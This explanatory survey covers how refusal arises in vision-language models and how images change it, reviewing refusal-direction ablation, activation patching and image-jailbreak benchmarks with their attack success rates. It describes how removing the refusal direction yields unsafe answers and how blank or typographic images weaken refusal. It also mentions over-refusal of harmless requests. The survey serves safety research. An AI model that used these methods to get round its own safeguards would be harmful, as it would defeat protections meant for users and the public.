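# Where refusal arises in vision-language models, and how images change it

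## How these models read images, and how refusal is found inside them

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use such models to read documents, describe photographs and operate software from screenshots. Developers train many of these models, like text-only assistants, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud.

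Attaching a blank image to a request can change whether a vision-language model refuses it. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 655 harmful requests to one version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, first as plain text and then with an empty white picture attached. The model refused 61.8% of them as text and 29.3% with the picture. Other models refused more often with the picture. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, refused 90.1% of the harmful requests as text and 96.8% with the picture, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. To explain both shifts, we first need to know how a model processes a picture before it produces its first word.

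### From the picture to the first word

An encoder network first cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Developers usually reuse an existing encoder, often one trained to match images with captions. A much smaller network, the projector, then converts the patch vectors to the length the language model uses. In Qwen3-VL, the projector has two layers and merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one (Qwen, 2025).

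The resulting vectors are called image tokens. They enter the language model's input just as word vectors do, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. An image takes up far more positions than a one-sentence request. In the set-up of *CoVeR* (2026), a study of how to reduce the number of image tokens, one image takes up 300 positions in Qwen3-VL-8B, 391 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 729 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

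Image tokens and text tokens then go together through the decoder, which is the language model itself, a stack of a few dozen layers. At every layer the model holds one vector for each input position. This vector is the hidden state, and each layer adds to it:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + f_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $i$ is the position, $\ell$ the layer, $a$ the contribution of attention and $f$ the contribution of a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention brings in information from other positions, but only earlier ones, because a mask blocks later ones. An image can therefore change the hidden states of the request's words only if it comes before them.

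After the user's material comes the chat template, a short run of fixed markers that closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's. Its final marker is the last input token. It can draw on the whole picture and the whole request, and the model computes the first word of its output from this position. It multiplies the final-layer hidden state there by an output matrix $E$, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

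$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\left(E\,h_N^{(L)}\right)$$

Refusals tend to open with a few stock words such as "Sorry", so the probabilities at this one position largely determine whether the model refuses, which is why most researchers measure refusal there. This works less well for models that reason before they answer, as Qwen3.5 does by default, because the last input token is then followed by the first word of the reasoning.

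### Where image and text meet

Fusion is where image and text information combine. In the design just described, it cannot happen in the encoder or the projector, because neither receives the text. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the two kinds of input interact only in the decoder, where attention is the only component that passes information between positions.

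Decoding means writing the answer token by token, and the model runs the whole input through every decoder layer before it writes anything. "Fusion before decoding" can therefore only mean that image and text are fused before the first answer token, though it is easy to misread as saying that they are already combined when they reach the decoder.

Two groups have tried to find the layers where image and text information mix. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues gave four LLaVA models questions about photographs and cut the attention links between groups of positions, a few layers at a time. In the lower layers, general information about the whole picture moved into the positions of the question's words. In the middle layers, information about the objects relevant to the question moved there too. The combined result reached the last position only in the higher layers. Song, Li and colleagues (2026),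 in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, used a blunter method on seven models and six benchmarks, setting the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at a chosen layer and recording how far accuracy fell. Accuracy collapsed when they did this at a few early layers. Beyond roughly layers 18 to 20 it made little difference, apparently because the text positions already held the necessary information. Four of the models, including LLaVA-1.5, also had one late layer where removing the image tokens lowered accuracy again.

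Both studies used questions whose answers are in the picture. But when the text states a harmful request in full, a model could refuse it without using the picture, and the layers that matter for refusal may not be the ones that matter for naming an object.

Some models keep image tokens out of the text sequence. OpenMOSS's *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model that uses cross-attention, in which text positions draw on image tokens stored separately. Twelve of its 48 decoder layers, one in every four, add image information, and the other 36 process only text. Gates on those 12 layers start at zero, so when training begins the language model behaves exactly as it did without the image encoder. The model still combines image and text inside the decoder before the first answer token, but at fewer layers.

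Developers describe some models, including Qwen3.5, as natively multimodal, meaning that they were trained on images and text together from the start. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on Qwen3.5, describes its training on interleaved text, image and video tokens, and Qwen's model card for the 9B version calls this "early fusion training". Despite the name, the basic architecture is the same as the one above. The card lists the model as a causal language model with a vision encoder, and the image tokens are still processed together with the text tokens inside the decoder.

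Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of its encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) compares the two families and notes that Qwen3.5 drops this repeated injection. Only 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B use full attention, and the rest use linear attention, which needs less compute. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether such differences affect refusal, because the two families also differ in training.

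### Why refusal was learnt mostly on text

An adapted model is a vision-language model made by attaching an image encoder to a language model that was already trained. Most models in this field are adapted models. The order of construction matters because if the language model could already refuse before the encoder was attached, it had learnt to do so from text.

The training that follows mainly teaches a model what pictures show. For Qwen3-VL, Qwen first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition. It then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed material. Qwen also filtered harmful categories out of its documents that combine text and images. OpenMOSS's list of the kinds of data in its instruction tuning includes question answering, document reading, mathematics and code, but not refusals.

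Some safety datasets, such as VLGuard, include images, and the LLaVA-1.5 version in the opening example comes from VLGuard's release. But developers have usually added such data to a model that had already learnt refusal from text. A natively trained model may also have learnt refusal mainly from text. It processed images throughout pre-training, but refusal comes mostly from the later stages, which could still consist largely of text.

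### The refusal direction

The main tool for finding refusal inside a model comes from text-only research. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens after the instruction. For each layer $\ell$ and each of those positions $i$ they took the average over the harmful set, $\mu$, and the average over the harmless set, $\nu$, and subtracted:

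$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}$$

This is called a difference in means, and it gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on separate validation instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

To remove the direction, they scaled $r$ to length one, written $\hat r$, and subtracted from each hidden state its component along $\hat r$, at every layer and every position:

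$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h)$$

To add it, they used the full vector at the one layer from which it came, again at all positions:

$$h' = h + r$$

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3.5-9B), but suppose they had three. Let the harmful average be (4, 5, 2) and the harmless average (1, 1, 2). Then $r$ = (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new request arrives with hidden state (2, 6, 3). Its component along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, close to the harmful average's 6.4. Removal gives

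(2, 6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.6, 1.2, 3),

which has a component of exactly zero along the direction and the same third number as before. Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives (4, 5, 2), which is the harmful average. Note that the harmless average has a component of 1.4 and not zero. Removing the direction therefore does not turn a harmful request's state into a typical harmless one. It pushes the state past that point.

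Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions as well. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Researchers still use this method routinely, but they vary it in ways that make numbers hard to compare between papers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused prompts with non-refused ones, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. It measures the refusal signal as the cosine between the hidden state and the refusal direction, at the last input token in Qwen3-8B but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) scores refusal from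 the first output position by comparing the probability of typical refusal words with that of all other words.

The choice between cosine and component matters once images are added, because an image could make the refusal signal look weaker by cosine while leaving the component unchanged. In the example above, the hidden state has length 7 and a component of 6 along the refusal direction, so its cosine with that direction is 6/7, or 0.86. If an image changed only the third number, from 3 to 9, the component would still be 6, but the length would rise to 11 and the cosine would fall to 0.55.

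The usual measure of behaviour is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge, now normally another model, counts as answered harmfully. A model can avoid refusing and still produce something useless or harmless, so this rate is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate. Arditi and colleagues scored the two separately, using a list of stock phrases to detect refusals and a safety classifier to detect harmful answers. Some papers count any compliant reply as a success, which gives higher figures. The rate with no attack also varies by model. On the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, it was 0.0% for Llama-2 7B and 7.0% for Qwen 7B, so a rate under attack is hard to interpret without the rate for the plain request.

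### What shows correlation and what shows cause

Studies of refusal in vision-language models use a few methods, and their disagreements are often about what a method can establish.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, built one from the difference in means at the final layer, and it distinguished harmful from harmless inputs with 98.7% accuracy on average across their models. Such a result shows that the information is present, but does not show whether the model uses it. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found directions in vision-language models that detected harm almost perfectly but did not control refusal.

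Reading hidden states through the output vocabulary is also correlational. The researcher multiplies the hidden state at an intermediate layer by the output matrix $E$, as if the model had stopped there, to see which words it would produce. Song and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL and got almost no correct answers before layer 18 and a marked rise afterwards. They concluded that the model had not integrated the image information before that layer. That fits their other results, but a low score at an early layer could also mean that the information is present in a form that the output matrix does not map to the right words. The same ambiguity affects any argument that uses this method to show that refusal arises late.

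To test whether something inside a model causes its output, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. One way is to add or remove a direction in the hidden state, but this needs a control because any large enough change there may disturb the answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models, adding or subtracting each model's own direction at two positions just before the answer. Subtracting it lowered the refusal measure by 0.09 to 0.28 on texts with an inserted passage that had raised refusal, and adding it raised the measure by 0.04 to 0.39 on the original texts. Changes half as large had a smaller effect. Random directions of the same size, used as a control, moved the measure by at most 0.02.

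Activation patching replaces one internal value with the value from another input. Leong and colleagues define its effect on a measure $m$, such as the model's tendency to comply, as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\left(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_{\text{other}})\right) - m(x)$$

where $z$ is the internal value and $x$ the original input. If the state at some position, copied from a harmless request into the run on a harmful one, makes the model much more inclined to comply, that position carries weight in the decision.

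Finally, attention blocking cuts communication between chosen positions. The model's mask already stops each position from drawing on later ones by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The researcher does the same to other pairs of positions, for example to stop the last input token from drawing on any image token at layers 10 to 15. A change in the answer shows that something important was passing between those positions at those layers. The method works only on ordinary attention, so it can't be used on three quarters of the layers in a hybrid such as Qwen3.5-9B.

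### Harmfulness, refusal and the tokens after the request

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions. Because their models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, the direction could represent "this is harmful", "refuse this", or a blend of the two.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a text model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared hidden states at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last input token. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions lay close to other harmful ones, so the grouping followed harmfulness. At the last input token, the same instructions lay close to the harmless ones that the model had accepted,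 so the grouping followed whether the model would accept or refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1, according to the slides by Zhao and colleagues.

To test whether the two directions have different causal effects, they followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as replies. For a harmless instruction, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the instruction were harmful, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

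A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary pointed out a weakness in this test. Answering "No" means "harmless" here, but "No" is also the kind of word a refusal contains, and a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by bringing out words that express refusal. On this reading, a drop in the refusal signal means only that the model has become less likely to produce such words, and its internal estimate of harm may be unchanged. With some text jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. The harmfulness result does not have the weakness the reader raised.

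Leong and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template markers after the instruction were deleted. They then examined those markers in six text models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, using harmful and harmless instructions of equal length. On harmful inputs, attention at the last position tended to shift from the instruction to the template. One attention head in Llama-3-8B, for example, moved its weight from a noun in the request to the marker "assistant". To test whether this shift mattered, the researchers used patching, which replaced information from the template positions with its counterpart from a harmless request. Patching a small number of heads was enough to move the model strongly towards compliance. Patching at the instruction's own words had much less effect, even with many heads. They conclude that the safety decision relies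 mainly on information at the template positions.

They also used probes to follow text attacks through the layers of Llama-3-8B, at the template positions nearest the answer. When an attack failed, the probes classified few states as harmful in the early layers, but the share rose steeply in the middle layers and ended near the level for plain harmful requests. It rose only a little when an attack succeeded. The probes' labels, like those of Arditi and colleagues, were based on whether the input was harmful, so at these positions the probes may be detecting the coming refusal as much as the harm.

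Both results come from text-only models, but they are directly relevant to images because the template's tokens come after both the picture and the request, in whichever order those appear, and can attend to both. An image could therefore change the refusal decision without changing how the model processes any word of the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues observed this in most of their tests, where the blank picture came after the request. The hidden states at the request's words stayed the same, but refusal still changed.

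## What the jailbreak benchmarks test, including those with generated images

Zhang, Feng and colleagues kept the wording of each request fixed and added an empty picture, so they could attribute the change in refusal to the picture. Many image-jailbreak benchmarks instead move the harmful part of a request out of the text and into the image, so the score depends on the new wording as well as on the picture.

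A benchmark input is explicitly harmful if its text states the harmful request, whatever the image shows, and implicitly harmful if its text is neutral and the harmful content is in the image.

### What goes in the text and what in the image

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) starts from 1,680 questions that GPT-4 wrote about forbidden topics. It turns the key phrase of each question into three kinds of image: a generated image, which an image generator makes to match the request; a typographic image, which shows the words themselves; and a combination of the two. It also rewords each question to refer to the image instead of naming the harmful thing. The standard benchmark is therefore implicitly harmful, although the released data also include an explicitly harmful wording.

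*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset now called HADES. Each of its 750 instructions contains one harmful keyword that a picture can show. Researchers use it with the same three kinds of image, but its original text states the request in full. With that text unchanged, attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 26.1% of the time without an image, 54.1% with a blank one and 68.1% with a related photograph.

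*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) uses only typographic images. Each image shows the harmful request as words, and the text prompt beside it is the same neutral sentence for every item. The set of 500 questions is called SafeBench.

VLGuard, which Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) released with *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, is mainly a training set of 2,000 images, with a separate test set. Its pictures come from existing collections of photographs, memes and advertisements and were not made to match a request. Each safe test picture has one harmless and one harmful instruction. Each unsafe picture has a single instruction, which the model should refuse because of what the picture shows.

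*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is meant to cover every combination of safe and unsafe images and text. Of its five combinations, three include an unsafe image, unsafe text or both. In the other two, the image and text are each safe alone, but in one of these combinations the two are harmful together. About 64% of the images in the full dataset come from earlier collections, including VLGuard, and image generators made the rest.

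| Benchmark | Year | Size of the test | Categories of harm | How its makers scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 2023 | 1,680 questions, 5,040 image-text pairs | 13, from illegal activity to health advice | GPT-4, with rules that differ by category |
| FigStep (SafeBench) | 2023 | 500 questions | 10 | Whether the answer serves the aim of the forbidden request |
| HADES | 2024 | 750 instructions, each with several images | 5: violence, financial crime, privacy, self-harm, animal abuse | A model trained to detect harmful answers |
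| VLGuard | 2024 | 1,000 images, 1,558 pairs | 4: privacy, risky behaviour, deception, hateful speech | Share of unsafe requests that the model answers |
| HoliSafe | 2025 | 1,796 images, 4,031 pairs | 7, with 18 subcategories | Three model judges, and a search for refusal phrases |

The four sets from 2023 and 2024 are outdated as tests of leading models. Their creators ran them on systems such as LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V, but researchers still use the material. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) uses HoliSafe as its main benchmark and the generated images of MM-SafetyBench as an outside check. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) draws on pictures from HADES, VLGuard, HoliSafe and MM-SafetyBench for its own test sets. One of these, VISAFE-EVAL, crosses eight image conditions with three kinds of text. Newer collections include *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026),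 which tests 17 models and labels how severe each harm is and how well it is hidden in the text and in the image.

### One request in five versions

A mild example shows how much depends on the design. Suppose the harmful request is about stealing a bicycle.

| Version | Text | Image | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | "How can I steal a locked bicycle?" | None | How the model treats the request without an image |
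| Explicitly harmful, blank image | Same as above | An empty white picture | The effect of having any image at all |
| Explicitly harmful, generated image | Same as above | A bicycle locked to a rack | The effect of what the picture shows, when compared with the blank version |
| Implicitly harmful, generated image | "How can I get this open?" | A bicycle locked to a rack | Whether the model infers harm from a picture and refuses |
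| Typographic image | A neutral sentence that refers to the picture | The words "steal a locked bicycle" | Whether harmful words in a picture lead to refusal as they do in text |

The first three versions have identical text, so any difference in the model's responses to them must come from the image. The last two versions differ from the text-only version in both text and image. If the model refuses the first version and answers the fourth, the image may have weakened refusal, or the model may have answered the new sentence even without the image.

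Another problem with the fourth version is that a picture of a locked bicycle doesn't show who owns it. A model that offers help may have failed to detect a theft, or it may have reasonably treated the user as an owner who had lost a key.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises both objections against studies that rely on implicitly harmful inputs, calling the first causal ambiguity and the second semantic ambiguity. The paper points out that fraud, privacy violations and economic harm, unlike a bomb, are not easy to recognise in a picture.

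### When the wording changes with the image

In MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate depends on the type of image. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 9.2% on the fraud questions as plain text, 20.1% with generated images and 72.7% with typographic ones. On the malware questions, generated images lowered the rate from 26.3% to 20.5%, while typographic images raised it to 65.9%.

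The low rate of harmful answers with generated images may partly reflect models' failure to understand the request, so it does not by itself show that typographic images are much better at weakening refusal. The reworded question no longer contains the key phrase. A typographic image supplies that phrase exactly, whereas a generated image only hints at it. A model that cannot tell that a picture stands for fraud is unlikely to give a harmful answer about fraud.

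Results from Wei and colleagues support this reading. They tested the same model with text that stated the harmful request in full. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 80.6% with generated images and 79.6% with typographic ones, and on HADES it was 77.3% and 73.7%. The two teams used different judges, so their absolute rates are not comparable, but the large gap between the two kinds of image disappeared.

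The wording of the text can also change how much safer one model looks than another. With the combined images from HADES, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 84.9% with explicit text and 67.0% with neutral text. The rate for InternVL-Chat-19B, a larger open model, rose from 31.7% with explicit text to 67.7% with neutral text. InternVL therefore looks far safer than LLaVA when the text is explicit, but about equally unsafe when it is neutral. The effect on InternVL also depends on the benchmark, since neutral text lowered its rate on MM-SafetyBench from 73.1% to 47.7%.

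To separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the information in it, researchers can keep the neutral text and replace the picture with a written description. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 200 items, counting an answer as safe if the model refused or gave a suitable warning. Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe answers to 16.0% of the items with pictures and 22.5% with descriptions, while InternVL2.5-8B's rate fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. The paper concludes that models are safer with descriptions, but opposite results from two vision-language models are weak evidence for that.

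### When the text gives the harm away

VLSBench addresses a different weakness, which is that the text in earlier benchmarks often described the harm that the image was supposed to carry. Hu and colleagues call this visual safety information leakage. They suspected that it explained why earlier researchers could make vision-language models refuse harmful image requests by training them on text alone.

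To measure it, they gave a judge $J$ the text $T$ and image $I$ of each item, and then the text alone. Leakage occurs when both inputs look unsafe:

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

Let $R_1$ be the share of items that the judge labels unsafe when given the image, and $R_2$ the share that it labels unsafe both with and without the image. The difference $R_1 - R_2$ is the share that it labels unsafe only with the image. On the image part of HarmBench, $R_1$ was 30.91% and $R_2$ was 30.00%, a difference of 0.91 percentage points. The difference was smaller on the other three sets: SafeBench, VLSafe and the plain requests from JailBreakV.

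These first figures are less reliable because the judge was Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier from Meta. In a separate test with neutral text, Hu and colleagues found that it recognised only 5 of 100 unsafe answers, while GPT-4o recognised 84. A judge that ignores pictures would find almost no difference on any dataset, so the GPT-4o results are better evidence. With GPT-4o as the judge, the difference ranged from 0 to 4.95 points. In every set, at least 92% of the items that it classified as unsafe with the image also looked unsafe from the text alone.

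The SafeBench result does not seem to apply to FigStep as Gong and colleagues built it. They gave every item the same neutral text, so a judge could not find that text unsafe for about half the items and safe for the rest. Hu and colleagues seem to have paired the typographic images with the original written questions instead. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes FigStep as safe text with an unsafe image.

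If the text reveals the harm, training a model to refuse harmful text should be enough to do well on a benchmark. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone raised its share of safe answers from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench and from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe. Fine-tuning on images and text gave 99.2% and 96.0%, respectively.

VLSBench has 2,241 image-text pairs in six categories. GPT-4o rewrote the questions to remove the harmful information, and people checked the result. About 63% of the images are generated. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 6.6% of the items before fine-tuning, 14.0% after fine-tuning on text and 21.3% after fine-tuning on images and text. Fine-tuning on text helped much less here than on the older sets, as expected if the questions in those sets leak the harmful content of the images.

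Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe answers on VLSBench rose from 13.8% to 67.4% after training on text alone, and to 78.4% after training on images and text. Text training was therefore enough for most of the improvement in this model, even though the questions did not state the harm. Some of the improvement may be over-refusal. Every VLSBench item is meant to be unsafe, so a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score.

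A model can still do well on a newer benchmark without using the image. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) asked 14 open models to judge whether items in six benchmarks were safe, and measured how well the models' risk scores ranked the items. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. On HoliSafe, the best AUROC was 0.914 without the picture and 0.890 with it. This is partly because the items compared put a safe and an unsafe request with the same picture, so only the text could distinguish them. A good HoliSafe score is therefore poor evidence that a model has used the image.

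A benchmark that keeps the text identical may still not test whether a model understands the picture. MSSBench pairs the same question with a safe and a dangerous scene. In its chat part, Barrios and Barrios found that the dangerous pictures tended to be larger files. A rule that classified a picture as unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested.

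Some researchers now check for these shortcuts when they build a dataset. The annotators for *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) kept a case only if its risk could not reasonably be inferred from the text. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) added 2,452 altered versions to 1,181 scenarios. They changed the evidence that makes a scenario safe or unsafe to test whether the model's answer changes as it should.

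### What counts as a failure

A safe answer need not be a refusal, so Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into refusals, warnings and unsafe replies. On VLSBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, refused in 15.3% of its answers and gave a suitable warning in 79.4%. By their standard, about 5% of its answers were unsafe. Counting only refusals as safe would have raised that figure to about 85%.

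Models may also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. On 200 VLSBench items, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 1.0% of the questions with their pictures and 19.5% without them, though the text was neutral in both cases. This is probably because the questions referred to a missing picture. Some models also look safe because they misunderstand the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that IDEFICS, an early open model, had a low attack success rate because it often produced irrelevant text.

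In eight of the 13 MM-SafetyBench categories, an answer fails if it contains harmful content. In the two political categories, it fails if it expresses an opinion. In the legal, financial and health categories, it fails unless the model says it is not qualified and warns of the risks. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed 79% to 95% of the questions in these last five categories without any image. They raise its average failure rate across all 13 categories to 41.0% for plain text and 45.4% with generated images. Across only the eight harmful-content categories, the average is 11.4% for plain text, 16.1% with generated images and 55.2% with typographic ones. The overall average alone doesn't show how rarely the model answered clearly harmful text, or how much of its apparent failure came from missing disclaimers.

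Judges disagree even about the same answers. Lee and colleagues scored the HoliSafe answers of each model in four ways:

| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.1% | 91.2% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 63.3% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 88.6% |

InternVL2.5-8B scores as safer under all four methods, but the gap is about 16 points with Claude as the judge and 7 with the phrase search. Changing the judge alone moves InternVL2.5-8B's attack success rate by 25 points, as large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to images.

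Phrase lists miss refusals in unfamiliar wording, and longer lists also flag answers that are not refusals. Model judges can overlook a harmful answer that avoids obviously harmful words. Wei and colleagues therefore combine a phrase list with two safety classifiers and count an attack as successful if at least two of the three classify it that way. When they choose examples for computing a direction in the model's hidden states, they keep only answers that all three classify the same way. This reduces labelling errors but also removes borderline answers, so the remaining refusals and harmful answers may be easier to separate than those the model normally gives.

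## How image requests compare with text requests

Vision-language models are often less safe when a harmful request comes with an image than when it comes as text alone. The gap is large for some models and absent for others, and in a few tests it reverses. Much of the evidence comes from comparisons that changed other things besides the image.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can isolate the effect of an image only by giving the same model two equivalent requests, one in text alone and one with an image. Comparing a vision-language model with the language model it was built from does not isolate this effect, because training on images usually changes the language model's weights too.

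The same judge must also score both sets of answers. On HoliSafe, changing the judge alone shifted one model's attack success rate by 25 points. The problem is worse when unsafe answers are rare. In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,000 replies from ten models, then had other models label the same replies. People labeled about 4.6% of the replies unsafe, or roughly 180. GPT-4o caught 91% of these, but it flagged about 870 replies in total, and only 19% of those were unsafe by the human labels. So many false positives could easily hide a gap of a few points between images and text.

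The number of attempts matters as well. Some researchers count an attack as successful if any one of several tries works. If each try succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

A rate over five tries is therefore not comparable with a rate over one.

The hardest condition to meet is that the text version be as indirect as the image version. If the text names a theft that the image prompt only implies, and the model refuses only the text, the word "steal" may have caused the refusal.

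### The same question with a photograph and in words

MSTS contains 400 handwritten prompts, each combining a short sentence with an ordinary photograph. The danger is clear only from the two together, as when a user asks whether to drink "this" and the photograph shows bleach. Röttger and colleagues made text versions by replacing the pronoun with the name of the thing in the photograph. Because people labelled every reply, the team limited the comparison between versions to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the small open model MiniCPM-2.6.

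Röttger and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it encouraged the dangerous act or helped with it. They classified a harmless reply as safe by accident if it missed the danger, for example because the model misunderstood the picture.

| Model | Type of reply | With photograph | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.6 | Unsafe | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| MiniCPM-2.6 | Safe by accident | 9.0% | 2.3% |
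| MiniCPM-2.6 | Safe, and recognised the danger | 83.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | Unsafe | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | Safe by accident | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | Safe, and recognised the danger | 93.4% | 98.5% |

MiniCPM-2.6 gave about 29 unsafe replies with photographs and 10 in text, while GPT-4o gave four each way. Equal rates do not mean that the photograph had no effect on any prompt. If $b$ prompts out of $n$ get an unsafe reply only with the photograph and $c$ only in text, the difference between the two rates is

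$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

For GPT-4o, $b$ and $c$ are equal but not necessarily zero. In Röttger and colleagues' examples of unsafe replies, GPT-4o advises on selling illegal knives in the photograph condition and on growing magic mushrooms in the text condition.

Both models misunderstood more prompts when a photograph was involved, and misunderstanding can make a model look safer than it is. With photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-2.6 had the same unsafe rate, 7.3%, but 53.0% of Qwen2-VL-7B's replies were safe only by accident. Excluding these accidentally safe replies raises the unsafe rate to 15.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 8.0% for MiniCPM-2.6. The same correction raises MiniCPM-2.6's text-only rate only slightly, to 2.6%, so its unsafe rate is still higher with photographs than with text.

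Some of that gap may still come from poor understanding. In one case MiniCPM-2.6 told the user to go ahead and hang "them" when the photograph showed a person. The annotators rightly called this unsafe, but the model may not have connected "them" with the person.

The MSTS result is better evidence about whether models recognise danger than about whether they refuse to help with it. The best answer to someone who asks whether to drink bleach is a firm "no", and most of the safe replies took that form. Given photographs, MiniCPM-2.6 declined without explanation in only 4.0% of its replies.

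Other changes to a prompt can matter more than the photograph. In half of the MSTS prompts, the user asks "Should I" do something, and in the other half the user states that they are going to do it. MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe replies to 3.0% of the questions in English, so most of its 29 unsafe replies to English prompts were to the statements. When native speakers translated the questions into Hindi, the unsafe rate rose to 36.5% with the same photographs.

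The text and image versions of the MSTS prompts also differ in directness, because the text names the dangerous thing while the model has to work it out from the image prompt. Hu and colleagues' VLSBench test, which replaced the pictures with descriptions, is a fairer comparison, but the two models it tested gave opposite results.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) also compared visually encoded requests with equally indirect text versions, using frontier models. With five tries allowed, the visual requests succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the text versions 10.7%. The two rates differed by less than 9 percentage points on each of five other models.

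The opposite design keeps the text request unchanged and adds a picture, so both versions are equally direct. Li and colleagues used this design in their HADES test, where adding a related photograph more than doubled attack success on LLaVA-1.5. This shows more cleanly than MSTS that an image can weaken safety, although LLaVA-1.5 is an old model with little safety training of its own. Misunderstanding the request can't explain the rise either, because the text stated it in full.

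### When the text is already a jailbreak

Some researchers start with text that already works as a jailbreak and vary the picture beside it. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) paired 5,000 such texts with four pictures each: a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph and a generated image on the topic of the request. They gave all 20,000 combinations to ten open models and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

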